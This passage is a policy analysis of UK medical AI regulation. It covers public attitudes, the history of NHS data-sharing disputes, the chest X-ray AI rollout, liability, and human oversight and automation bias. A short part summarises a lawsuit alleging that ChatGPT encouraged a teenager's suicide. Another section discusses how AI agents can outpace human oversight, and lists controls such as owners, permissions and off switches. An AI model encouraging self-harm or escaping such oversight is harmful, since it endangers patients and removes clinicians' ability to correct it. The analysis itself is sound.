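The MHRA says the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and calls this the largest UK engagement of its kind on regulating healthcare technology. Most of these people answered a survey, and few discussed regulation at any length. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) covers the largest group, 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff. The polling company Ipsos questioned another 2,214 adults in December 2025, so these two surveys alone account for more than 12,000 people. The Health Foundation survey was the third in an annual series and began in July 2025, two months before the Commission existed, though that does not make it less accurate.

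The 761 people and organisations that answered the call for evidence could explain their views more fully, but they were self-selected. According to the MHRA, in each main group, between 58% and 81% of respondents disagreed that the current safety and performance standards were sufficient. Patients and the public wanted the most change, with 34% asking for "significant reform" and 35% for a "complete overhaul". Most healthcare professionals, providers and industry respondents preferred significant reform.

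The groups differed most on data governance and privacy, where 82% of patient and public respondents thought the rules were insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents.

The most considered opinions came from a much smaller exercise. *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* (Ipsos, 2026) describes three workshops that Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026, online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The 78 participants, who broadly reflected the wider population, heard from experts and worked through real uses of AI before deciding what regulators should prioritise.

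*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants put accuracy ahead of speed. They generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They valued speed as a way to cut waiting lists, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. They also wanted regulators to keep monitoring tools after launch and to be able to step in. The Health Foundation developed five principles from these results, including putting accuracy first, making human oversight a condition of use, matching regulation to risk, and making sure that AI does not lead to worse care for any group.

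Workshop participants could make distinctions that a poll would miss. For example, they accepted lighter requirements for administrative tools as long as oversight remained. But 78 people are too few to show how common a view is, and after three workshops on regulation, they were no longer typical patients. Representatives of the Commission also helped design the research and could attend the in-person sessions as observers.

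The charity coalition National Voices held separate online workshops with 26 people from groups that consultations often miss: young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. Participants wanted plain information, a person to speak to and the chance to opt out. Those with a learning disability warned that serious mistakes could easily destroy trust.

### Support with conditions

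Most people want medical AI to be regulated, according to surveys by different organisations. When the Health Foundation asked people to choose between pairs of priorities, 71% preferred strict rules to encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK. In another pair, 72% chose having a lot of evidence that tools work, while 28% chose having them quickly.

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026. Of these, 76% wanted AI tools used in patient care to be officially approved and regulated, even if this slowed adoption. Only 17% thought doctors should be free to choose tools without official approval.

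In a survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI in general, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier.

The December poll by Ipsos gives more direct support to the first link in ai@cam's argument. People trusted health advice from general chatbots relatively little, but trusted it considerably more when the AI came through the NHS or a health professional. The name of a trusted institution therefore seems to raise confidence. It is less clear that regulation explains this, since people may trust the NHS because of the doctors and nurses they have met.

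Confidence also varies by use and by group. In a regional survey by NHS North East and North Cumbria, 84% of respondents were aware of AI in healthcare but only 37% trusted it. Many opposed its use in mental health, end-of-life care and the treatment of children. The Health Foundation found that, across the UK, women, young people and those in insecure or low-paid work were less positive than others. In the lowest socioeconomic group, 22% expected AI to improve the quality of care and 28% expected it to make care worse.

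NHS staff are much keener on AI than the public. In the same survey, 80% of staff supported using it for patient care, compared with 54% of the public, and 61% agreed that it was safe, compared with 32%. NHS staff in the King's survey were also more willing than other people to let doctors choose tools without official approval, but 67% of them still wanted approval first. That survey included only 193 NHS workers.

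Staff have their own reason to want clear rules, because they may be blamed when AI makes a mistake. King's College London asked people whom they would hold most responsible if AI helped to read a scan and a problem was missed. A third (34%) chose the doctor or other professional using the tool, 10% the regulators that approved it and 6% the company that made it. In the call for evidence, half of healthcare professionals said liability law was insufficient for AI. A doctor who follows official guidance on an approved tool has a better defence than one who uses an app found online, so regulation could make cautious doctors more willing to use AI even if it did not increase patients' confidence.

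### Why stated conditions are weak evidence of behaviour

People can tell a pollster that safety matters more than speed without giving anything up. The King's question left out how long approval would take and what patients would miss in the meantime. Someone who has waited five months for a scan result might answer differently from someone who is well.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers substantially. King's asked half its sample whether they would trust a doctor or an AI system more to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke, and 58% chose the doctor. When it told the other half that the doctor was at the end of a long and busy shift, only 45% did. Patients in a crowded hospital are choosing between AI and a tired doctor, or between AI and no doctor.

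The survey also shows that many people who want regulation still use unregulated tools. About 41% of the sample had used a chatbot for health advice or support, and 76% wanted official approval for tools in patient care, so at least 17% must be in both groups. Someone can take a risk with their own health and still expect the NHS to check the tools it uses on everybody.

The gap between opposing AI in the NHS and using chatbots is clearest among young adults. Among people aged 18 to 24, 49% opposed the NHS using AI to help with clinical decisions, the highest share of any age group, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 88% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for some purpose, almost twice the share among those aged 65 and over. They were also less than half as likely as the oldest group to say that a professional must always review AI's decisions about their care.

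King's also asked people to guess what percentage of GPs used AI in clinical decisions. The average guess was 39%, but the figure in a 2025 survey of GPs was 8%. If people think AI is that common and still go to the doctor, distrust of AI is probably not keeping many of them away.

Little research covers people's real experience of healthcare AI. A Health Foundation review for the Commission found 32 UK studies of public attitudes published since 2020, most of which asked about hypothetical tools. In the King's survey, 8% of people said a GP or other professional had used a chatbot during their consultation. Of these, 54% were comfortable with it. Among everyone else, 24% thought they would be.

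Experience with AI may make people more confident in it. If so, a country would be mistaken to wait for confidence before introducing AI. But only 171 people had this experience, and doctors may be more open about using AI with patients who seem relaxed about it. The Health Foundation's surveys are also a reason for caution, because people's knowledge of how the NHS uses technology and data rose between 2023 and 2025 while their attitudes to particular uses barely changed.

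### Experiments on checks and labels

A better test would describe the same tool in different ways to different people, as the Health Foundation did with human checking. It told half its public sample that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that they would not. Among those told that staff would check, 50% were happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower among those told there would be no check, especially for diagnosis and treatment. This shows that a safeguard can change people's answers, but the experiment did not test the effect of regulatory approval.

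Scharowski and colleagues came closer in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They surveyed 302 people about a range of AI uses and found that a label showing a system had passed an audit raised people's trust and stated willingness to use it. The effect was larger when the stakes were high. In interviews, people thought labels could ease worries about privacy, but worries about performance were harder to settle.

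These results support ai@cam's argument, but they only measure what people say they would do. A label can also only influence people who see it. To test the whole argument, researchers would need to offer a tool with and without official approval and count how many doctors or patients used it. The Commission's research programme did not include such a trial, so the best evidence on behaviour comes from past cases.

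### Health records

Distrust has repeatedly hindered plans to reuse patients' records. In 2013 NHS England prepared a programme called care.data, which would copy records from GP surgeries into a national database and link them to hospital data. The leaflet it sent to households in January 2014 contained no opt-out form, and many people did not remember receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had released hospital data to a society of actuaries, who work for insurers. NHS England paused the programme that February, and the government closed it in 2016, by which time more than a million people had opted out of data sharing.

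A similar plan failed in 2021. In May, NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's data systems, announced that it would start collecting GP records on 1 July for planning and research. More than a million people opted out of wider data sharing in June. Ministers delayed the collection, then postponed it indefinitely and promised that researchers would have to analyse the records in a secure system and could not take copies away.

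Only about 5% of patients had opted out when ministers gave way, so most people's records were still available. Many of the other 95% had probably never heard of the plan, so they cannot be counted as supporters. Distrust stopped the project because a determined minority, privacy campaigners and many GPs objected together, and the GPs were legally responsible for the records. A project like this can therefore fail even if most patients would have accepted it.

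Researchers were training an AI model called Foresight to predict patients' future health, using records from 57 million people in England with names and other direct identifiers removed. In 2025 the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that GPs had supplied some of the data for Covid-19 research, and that nobody had consulted the committee about using it to train Foresight. NHS England paused the project while it looked into the complaint. The data sat in a secure NHS system, so the dispute was mainly about permission.

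*Most people support sharing health data for AI* reports that 75% of more than 7,000 adults would share at least some health data to develop AI in the NHS. Healthcare Management's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* adds that about two-thirds had high or moderate trust in the NHS with their data. But support depends on the details. In the King's survey, 40% were comfortable with the NHS using their records to train AI if the data could not identify them, and 33% if it could.

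Data into Action's *Public and patient perspectives on non-traditional health data uses* similarly finds that people generally accept academic research on health records, but worry about misuse and a lack of public benefit when companies get access or when someone uses the records to train AI. Foresight's supporters could fairly call it academic research, but its critics saw it as a new use that patients and GPs had never agreed to.

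OpenSAFELY shows that better arrangements for handling patient records can win support. Researchers led by a team at Oxford built it in 2020 to study Covid-19 using the records of tens of millions of GP patients. Researchers who use it write their analysis on dummy data, and the system runs it on the real records without letting them browse or remove those records. The public can see a log of what was run. The doctors' bodies that objected to Foresight have backed OpenSAFELY. Emergency powers gave it a legal basis during the pandemic, so it did not start on trust alone. But its design dealt with the main objection to care.data, that copies of people's records would leave the NHS's control.

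These cases are good evidence for the Cambridge argument. They also fit ai@cam's warning that PR campaigns cannot create confidence, since care.data failed despite a leaflet to every household.

### Embryo research after Warnock

British supporters of regulation often cite embryo research as a success. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Oldham in 1978, when no law covered the technique. The government then asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what should be allowed. In 1984 the committee recommended permitting research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, but only under licence from a new statutory body.

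In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority that year. In 1990 MPs backed the research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991. Parliament has since allowed more controversial techniques under the same regulator, including embryonic stem cell research in 2001 and, in 2015, mitochondrial donation, which uses a third person's egg to prevent some inherited diseases.

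A strict limit and a regulator to enforce it gave uneasy MPs something they could vote for. Scientists and families affected by inherited disease also helped bring about the change by campaigning hard between the two votes. But the research had nearly been banned, and it seems unlikely that Parliament would have approved it without any licensing.

IVF had already spread to clinics, and couples were using it, before the Act passed. The regulator mattered most for research that much of the country found morally troubling and that opponents had the votes to stop. Medical AI has not faced a serious attempt at a ban in Britain, so the comparison fits disputed uses of patient records better than software that reads X-rays.

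### Chatbots

General-purpose chatbots have become popular for health advice without any of this. King's College London found that 15% of UK adults had used one for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 25% had used one as well as contacting the NHS. One in ten had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

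The most common reasons people gave King's for doing this were convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and not knowing whether a problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). A quarter said they were waiting too long for the NHS. Only 14% listed the expected quality of the advice among their top three reasons, which fits the Ipsos finding that many people use chatbots for health without trusting them much.

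One case has partly tested whether a widely reported death could end this kind of confidence. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old American boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and newspapers around the world covered the case. OpenAI's count of weekly users still rose from about 700 million that month to 800 million in October. Some people may have stopped asking ChatGPT about their mental health, which the total would not show.

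The popularity of chatbots does not prove that they improve care. Of the people who had used them for health, 59% thought they had been good for their physical health, but 21% had decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot said. Some of that 21% will have avoided an unnecessary GP appointment and others may have missed a serious illness, but nobody is following them up to find out which.

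### AI note-taking

Doctors have behaved in much the same way with AI note-taking. In a 2025 survey by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners, 28% of GPs said they used AI in their clinical work, most commonly for note-taking. NHS England published guidance on these tools in April 2025. By June it was warning the health service that products that did not meet its standards were already widely used.

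Data protection law and doctors' professional duties still applied, but neither specified which AI products were good enough, and many GPs used AI anyway.

A GP can see straight away that a note-taking tool saves ten minutes, and can check the draft by reading it. The GP therefore needs an independent test less than a hospital manager choosing software to find lung cancer, who cannot tell from a demonstration how many tumours it will miss. Akerlof's problem is much less severe when buyers can judge a product by trying it. The GP can still miss errors, because a missing allergy is harder to spot than a wrong word. The errors patients have reported to Healthwatch suggest that some doctors do not check carefully enough.

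### Where trusted institutions need to come first

Chatbots and note-taking tools spread quickly because one person could decide to use them and soon benefit. A national AI model trained on GP records needs the cooperation of thousands of surgeries, the NHS bodies that hold the data, ministers and enough patients. Any of these groups can stop it, and patients whose records it uses may get nothing in return for years. For projects like this, ai@cam is probably right that trustworthy institutions have to come first.

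The case is less certain for tools that hospitals buy with public money. Managers have to justify the purchase and may be blamed if the tool fails, so they have good reason to want an independent assessment. But public distrust does not always stop a purchase. In 2023 NHS England awarded a contract worth up to £330 million for a national data platform to a group led by the American company Palantir, despite protests from doctors and privacy campaigners. Support from NHS England and ministers was enough to start the platform, although some hospitals were slow to join.

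When people can adopt a tool on their own, regulators have to catch up with its use. Their main job is then to find out whether the tool improves care, which neither the number of users nor their satisfaction can show. Regulating a tool is also harder once it is popular, because withdrawing it would deprive doctors and patients of something they have come to rely on.

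## What holds up AI in NHS hospitals after approval?

After an AI product is approved, staff at each hospital must still choose between rival tools, agree a contract, satisfy their own safety and data protection officers, connect the software to their systems, test it on local scans and train the people who will use it. If hospitals can manage only a few such projects a year, faster approval will mostly increase the number of products waiting to be introduced.

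The AI Diagnostic Fund, which NHS England announced in June 2023, comes close to a test of what delays AI after approval. It provided £21 million for 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, working in 12 regional imaging networks, to install AI for chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. Suppliers had to show that they met MHRA requirements before they could bid, so waiting for device approval cannot explain the delays that followed.

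### Planned and actual dates

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers the fund from March to September 2024. The team, led from University College London, held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Ten networks took part, and the researchers studied three closely.

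| | Contracts | AI in use with patients |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The plan allowed one month between contract and first use, but these networks needed two to six. Across the whole programme, the first trusts started using the tools in April 2024, according to the team's fuller report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), though the earlier paper gives May. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using them, and by June 2025, 43 were.

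By July 2026 the total had risen to 64 trusts, with AI supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). The consultancy KPMG wrote the article, based on an interview with Rob Dale, the programme's lead at NHS England. The programme therefore reached nearly all its trusts, but about two and a half years after the first ones should have started.

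### Where the time went

A trust normally begins with a business case, which sets out what problem a tool will solve and where the money will come from. In this programme NHS England supplied the money. Katharine Halliday, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, described funding as a major barrier to diagnostic AI in *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund*, so a trust without such a grant may well take longer.

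Each network then asked suppliers for bids and received between four and nine. Panels of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and managers scored them. Some panel members doubted that they could tell the bids apart, and several complained that the paperwork was so long and technical that they might miss something important. This is a mild form of the problem Akerlof described, in a market where every product had already met the regulator's requirements. Few bids dealt with how the tool would fit local systems, and several panel members thought a demonstration on their own hospital's systems would have helped.

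Only two of the 16 suppliers that bid won contracts in the networks studied. Losing companies questioned the decisions, and some alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some networks chose a lead trust whose contract the other trusts would adopt. In others, each trust did its own contracting, which delayed the next stage by several weeks.

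The next stage was clinical safety and data protection, for which each trust had its own committees and forms. Many trusts could not or would not accept another trust's documents, even for the same product, and some committees met rarely. In one trust, the clinical safety officer sped up the decision by assessing the list of possible hazards during a long project meeting.

The tool also had to collect images from the system that stores scans and send its results back to the radiologists' worklist. Trusts had bought these systems from different companies, so engineers often had to repeat the work at each trust. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common platform, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install.

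Staff then tested the software on old scans and ran it in "shadow mode" before anyone used its results in patient care. Suppliers trained "super users", who taught their colleagues to make their own assessment before looking at the AI's. Trusts had to provide performance figures from before they introduced the AI, so that NHS England could measure its effect. Seven networks struggled to provide these quickly, partly because the data was in separate systems.

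Some of this work protects patients. ai@cam wants hospitals to ask whether a system is safe to use "here, by these people", and answering that takes local testing and training. But it doesn't require each trust to have its own version of every form. Ramsay and colleagues found that dedicated project managers made an important difference. Without them, healthcare staff often did the work on top of their normal duties, and the busy winter period slowed them further.

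The researchers could not say how many months of delay each obstacle caused. They interviewed people who were closely involved in the programme, and one of the two networks that stayed out of the study was having extensive difficulties, so the difficulties overall may have been somewhat worse than the study found.

### What hospitals got for the effort

The Royal Surrey County Hospital introduced its AI tool in stages, starting in September 2024 with patients referred by GPs and adding the emergency department on 11 March 2025. This order was sensible because emergency departments have more staff with access to scans, and those staff change more often. One trust in the evaluation worried that it could not be sure all its emergency department staff had been trained. In the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, staff credit the tool with helping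 to cut waiting times sharply.

Dale attributes the national programme's progress to sharing. Trusts that were further ahead had to pass on their documents, and NHS England decided at the start how it would measure success. He says the time taken to report abnormal X-rays fell from about eight days to four, and the time taken to report all X-rays fell from five days to four. According to LBC, the government drew its figures from 25 trusts. The figures compare the same service before and after AI was introduced, so extra staff or a smaller backlog could explain part of the improvement.

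The University College London team's second study found less consistent results. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), three of the researchers report that the number of patients called for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, for unclear reasons. The tools lowered overall costs, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. Staff and patients were generally positive. Many trusts were poorly equipped to measure the tools' effect, and their ability to do so seems not to have affected whether they got funding. This poor capacity for measurement is hard to reconcile with Dale's account of consistent tracking.

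A randomised trial in five English trusts tested the main claim for these tools, that moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue leads to faster treatment. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says AI sped up radiologists' reports but did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. A patient with a suspicious X-ray usually still needs a CT scan and other tests, and the trial did not change that part of the process. This fits the other team's finding that outcomes were better in trusts without major shortages of CT capacity.

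*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays requested by GPs. The tools might still help by flagging X-rays for expert review. The AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, about 30% of the total, and experts who reviewed these found something that needed action in 6,750. But they had to review about four X-rays for each such finding, and the NHS is short of radiologists' time.

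Less than three months after the trial, ministers promised another £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. As reported in Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026), the announcement relies on the faster reporting times. A hospital can therefore do everything needed to deploy an approved tool and still not diagnose patients sooner.

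### Starting again at every trust

Most products have to win over trusts one at a time, without the kind of national programme that chest imaging had. In June 2026 Lord Drayson, a former science minister who once ran a medical AI company, described an extreme case to witnesses at the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry. He had helped bring a blood glucose monitoring product for diabetes in pregnancy into the NHS. He said that each trust repeated the whole procurement process, and that ten years after the product was invented, only half of the patients who could benefit had access to it.

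A month later Fiona Bride, a senior official at the health department, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that a supplier had to deal with around 200 people with different requirements. The government plans an "innovation passport" to simplify the checks each trust has to make. Under a separate national programme, the NHS will have to fund some products if NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, finds them cost-effective. New medicines are already funded this way. Bride said some AI might not suit this route and would need another.

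The mandate might help with the familiar problem that a trust can afford to try a product but not to keep it. It would not supply the staff to make the product work. Pritesh Mistry of the King's Fund, a health think tank, told the committee in June that the NHS has "an implementation and an impact problem" rather than a shortage of innovation. He estimated, very roughly, that a trust should spend a third of its budget for a new technology on the product and two-thirds on training, new ways of working and connecting systems. He said that in practice trusts often buy the technology without funding this other work.

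If the new £20 million all went to the 60 or so acute trusts without chest X-ray AI, each would get about £330,000. A trust that spent it all on software would need another £660,000 to make good use of it, by Mistry's ratio. The true figure may be lower, since the University College London team found that the costs of introducing the tools were modest for a radiology department. But trusts had kept incomplete records of these costs, and some had covered the work by taking clinicians and IT staff away from other duties. This keeps recorded spending low, but patients may wait longer for other care.

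Companies could carry more of the cost. Mistry described contracts under which a supplier helps to introduce its product and is paid only if the NHS sees an agreed benefit. This gives the supplier a reason to care about training and integration. But the trust must be able to measure the benefit, which many of the trusts in the chest programme could not do well. A small company may also not be able to wait for payment.

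Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation was therefore right to call the NHS's capacity the real test of the Commission's plans. Ministers have offered money for particular tools, but a trust also needs permanent staff who can assess future tools and connect them to its systems. Mistry warned that trusts often take money from technology budgets to cover other pressures, so funding for those staff would probably need protection.

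### The Commission's plan for hospitals

The Commission wants makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each to have distinct duties under what it calls a shared-responsibility model. When a company sells an AI device to a hospital, the contract would set out which risk controls each side provides. HTN reports that the aim is to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For a chest X-ray tool, the contract might require the company to warn the trust of known faults, and the trust to tell the company when it buys a new scanner.

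Sharing responsibility can also lead everyone to assume somebody else is checking. Das-Gupta and Begley, who run an NHS innovation body in south London, responded to the call for evidence by arguing that poorly defined responsibility is the biggest risk, and that no two parties' duties should overlap. In *Aligning vision and reality* (2026), they also say that assessments of AI should cover cost-effectiveness, which the Commission's summary of the evidence had largely left out. This matters because a safe and accurate tool can still be a poor use of a hospital's time, as the negligible health gain from chest X-ray AI shows.

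The Commission also recommended that the UK's health departments develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for introducing and using specific types of product. Hospitals could use it to judge whether they have the right risk controls and management in place. Those that share their own methods would get access to a repository of what others have done.

A repository would have helped in the chest programme, where trusts had little guidance and benefited from each other's documents. It will save less time if each trust still insists on its own forms. Requiring contributions in return for access also favours hospitals that already have material to share, although the least experienced hospitals need it most. The health departments could give those hospitals access first and ask them to contribute later.

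### Who is liable when the tool is wrong

In every group of respondents, between 77% and 88% told the Commission that the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, Browne Jacobson reports. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, later published its final statement on AI harms, on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the statement's more reassuring theme, that existing English law can deal with these harms without a special framework for AI. The statement is not law, and courts have so far decided few cases on the subject.

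Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. A patient who sues for negligence must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this probably caused the harm. Under the long-standing *Bolam* test, doctors have taken reasonable care if a responsible body of their profession would support what they did and that view has a logical basis.

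Suppose a program marks a chest X-ray as normal when the X-ray shows a tumour. If the radiologist relied on the program without looking properly, they were probably negligent and the trust, as their employer, is liable. If the trust let untrained staff use the program, it is itself at fault. If the company built the program carelessly, the patient can still claim against the trust, because a hospital cannot hand its duty of care to a supplier. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reproduces the statement's example, in which an NHS trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect.

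The trust can then try to recover the money from the company, either through the contract or under a 1978 law on sharing liability. The Commission recognised that this makes the wording of the contract important. But the trust will recover little if the company has no money. One trust in the chest imaging evaluation had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

If everybody took reasonable care and the program was still wrong, an injured patient may have no claim in negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets someone injured by a faulty physical product sue the maker without proving carelessness, but it does not clearly cover software sold on its own. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks the Act might apply to AI built into an X-ray machine but not to a chatbot. Two patients injured in the same way by similar software could therefore have different rights because of how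 the hospital bought it. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, is reviewing the definition of a product, and Clyde & Co expected a public consultation before the end of 2026.

The Commission asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients have redress. HTN quotes the recommendation as covering patients whose care "falls below what is reasonably expected". Read literally, that wording is close to the existing test for negligence and would exclude patients who were harmed although their doctors and hospital did nothing wrong. A scheme that paid for harm without proof of fault would cover them, but ministers would have to decide whether the NHS or the companies should fund it.

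Doctors also face risk if they refuse to use AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who might be negligent for not using a system that is good at finding tumours, if there was no logical reason to leave it out. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned that doctors and the NHS could face claims over mistakes made by AI tools unless the rules change.

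It is not clear that any of this has slowed adoption much. Some senior doctors in the chest programme asked who would be accountable if the AI missed something, and did not get an answer in their training. But Ramsay and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to procurement, paperwork, computer systems and a lack of staff time. A clearer law would be fairer to patients and might reassure doctors, but it would not have helped hospitals connect the software any sooner.

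### Approval or deployment

Half of the 66 trusts had chest AI in use somewhere between 17 and 24 months after NHS England announced the fund. Companies in the European industry survey reported a similar time, 19–22 months, for getting a device certificate. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered all kinds of device and a different regulator. But it suggests that deployment can take as long as approval. After getting a product approved once, a company still has to repeat deployment at each new customer.

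On one reading, this supports the Cambridge argument. ai@cam said that the institutions innovation needs include those that deploy AI. Approved tools reached patients late because those institutions were short of staff, common systems and experience. Poor deployment may also discourage invention. Mistry told the Lords that investors are reluctant to back start-ups that put the NHS first, because the NHS takes so long to adopt their products.

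The evidence supports the part of the argument about trust less strongly. Staff mostly liked the tools, and the main delays did not come from patients or doctors refusing to use them. The NHS trusts lacked project managers and compatible computers, but a hospital can lack both and still be honest and accountable. ai@cam's case here depends on competence, which is the least distinctive part of what it means by a trustworthy institution.

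For chest X-ray software, a sceptic would be largely right to conclude from the same evidence that device regulation matters little either way. Approval did not make the tools spread quickly, and stricter or looser rules would not have made the trusts' safety committees meet more often. Sixteen suppliers were ready to bid, so the MHRA's requirements had not left the market short of products.

But the programme could not include products that had failed to meet those requirements, or that companies had abandoned because of the cost. It also does not show what would have happened without them. NHS England used MHRA compliance to decide who could bid. Without that check, the panels would have had more to assess, and they already struggled to compare products. Ramsay and colleagues also note that AI was new to regulators as well as hospitals, and that the resulting lack of guidance added to the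 uncertainty.

Whether hospitals or the regulator cause the longer delay therefore depends on the product. Where several approved tools already exist, more project managers and shared paperwork would probably get AI to patients sooner than more assessors at the MHRA would. Hospitals can't begin adopting the first tool of its kind until the regulator has decided what evidence to ask for.

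## Does requiring human oversight protect patients or limit the benefit?

Once a hospital starts using an AI tool, managers and regulators have to decide how much it may do without a clinician's approval. Human oversight means that a person can check what the tool does, overrule it and take responsibility for the result. This protects patients when the person catches the tool's mistakes. But if the person overrules correct answers, or patients wait days for an approval that adds nothing, oversight reduces the tool's benefit. This possible conflict makes human oversight a hard test for the Cambridge argument.

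### What ai@cam wants to protect

ai@cam reports that people in its public dialogues consistently wanted humans to stay in control of decisions about care. Lawrence (2024), in *How Do We Cope with Rapid Change Like AI/ML?*, quotes a Liverpool participant who thought AI should be "like a co-pilot to someone". The MHRA found a strong consensus for human control in the call for evidence. Industry respondents also supported keeping a human in the loop, and they have a commercial reason to do so because purely advisory products can fall into a lower risk class.

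ai@cam doubts that putting a person in the loop is enough. Suppose a GP has 80 test results to approve at the end of the day, and software has already marked 74 of them "normal, no action". The GP signs off all 80, but the software has in effect settled the 74 unless something makes the GP look again.

The problem grows with AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. Lawrence (2026), in *Agentic AI and Security*, warns that incidents unfold faster than people can review them, and that many organisations lack a "judgement layer" to pick out what matters. He puts human communication at about 2,000 bits a minute and computer communication in the billions. His warning was about computer security, but a doctor supervising several agents on a busy ward could fall behind in the same way.

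ai@cam calls the long-term cost "agentic debt". It builds up when an organisation lets AI displace the points at which people would normally have used their judgement. The term resembles "intellectual debt", which people take on when they use an answer before they know why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on that basis.

A hospital might let an AI agent sort referral letters while a consultant checks the order. A year later the agent also books the scans, and the consultant stops reading the letters. Then the consultant retires, and the hospital loses their knowledge of which vague symptoms should cause concern. Each step saved time, but if the agent starts making mistakes, nobody left at the hospital can easily spot them or take over.

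ai@cam doesn't say how to measure this debt or how much would be too much. Borrowing can also be sensible, as it was with aspirin. A hospital that gets patients scanned three weeks sooner may reasonably accept some dependence on the agent, provided that it knows what it would do if the agent failed.

To protect human judgement, ai@cam suggests policies, evidence requirements and limits on the actions AI can take. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, a set of Cambridge teaching slides, gives more practical detail, recommending that every agent have a named owner, a recorded version, limited permissions and an off switch. Each agent should also pause when it is unsure, and log what it did and who approved it. Most of these controls would work on an agent that acts without a clinician approving each step.

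Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. They describe steering agents, monitoring their work as it happens and auditing it afterwards. Adomaitis and Janson, of the Swedish research institute RISE, also write that the aim of oversight is for people to be able to step in at the right level and time, without approving "every micro-step".

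### When doctors follow a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the other half.

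All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Healthcare professionals told the Commission that a lack of such training increases automation bias. That is plausible, but this trial suggests that training does not remove the bias. The trial was small, and its AI was wrong in half its cases, so a hospital would not keep such a tool. The bias could be larger with a better tool, because doctors who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

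Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

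Hospitals can reduce the problem by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's, as suppliers taught staff to do in the chest X-ray programme. But a doctor who first reads every scan in full saves little or no time by using the AI.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

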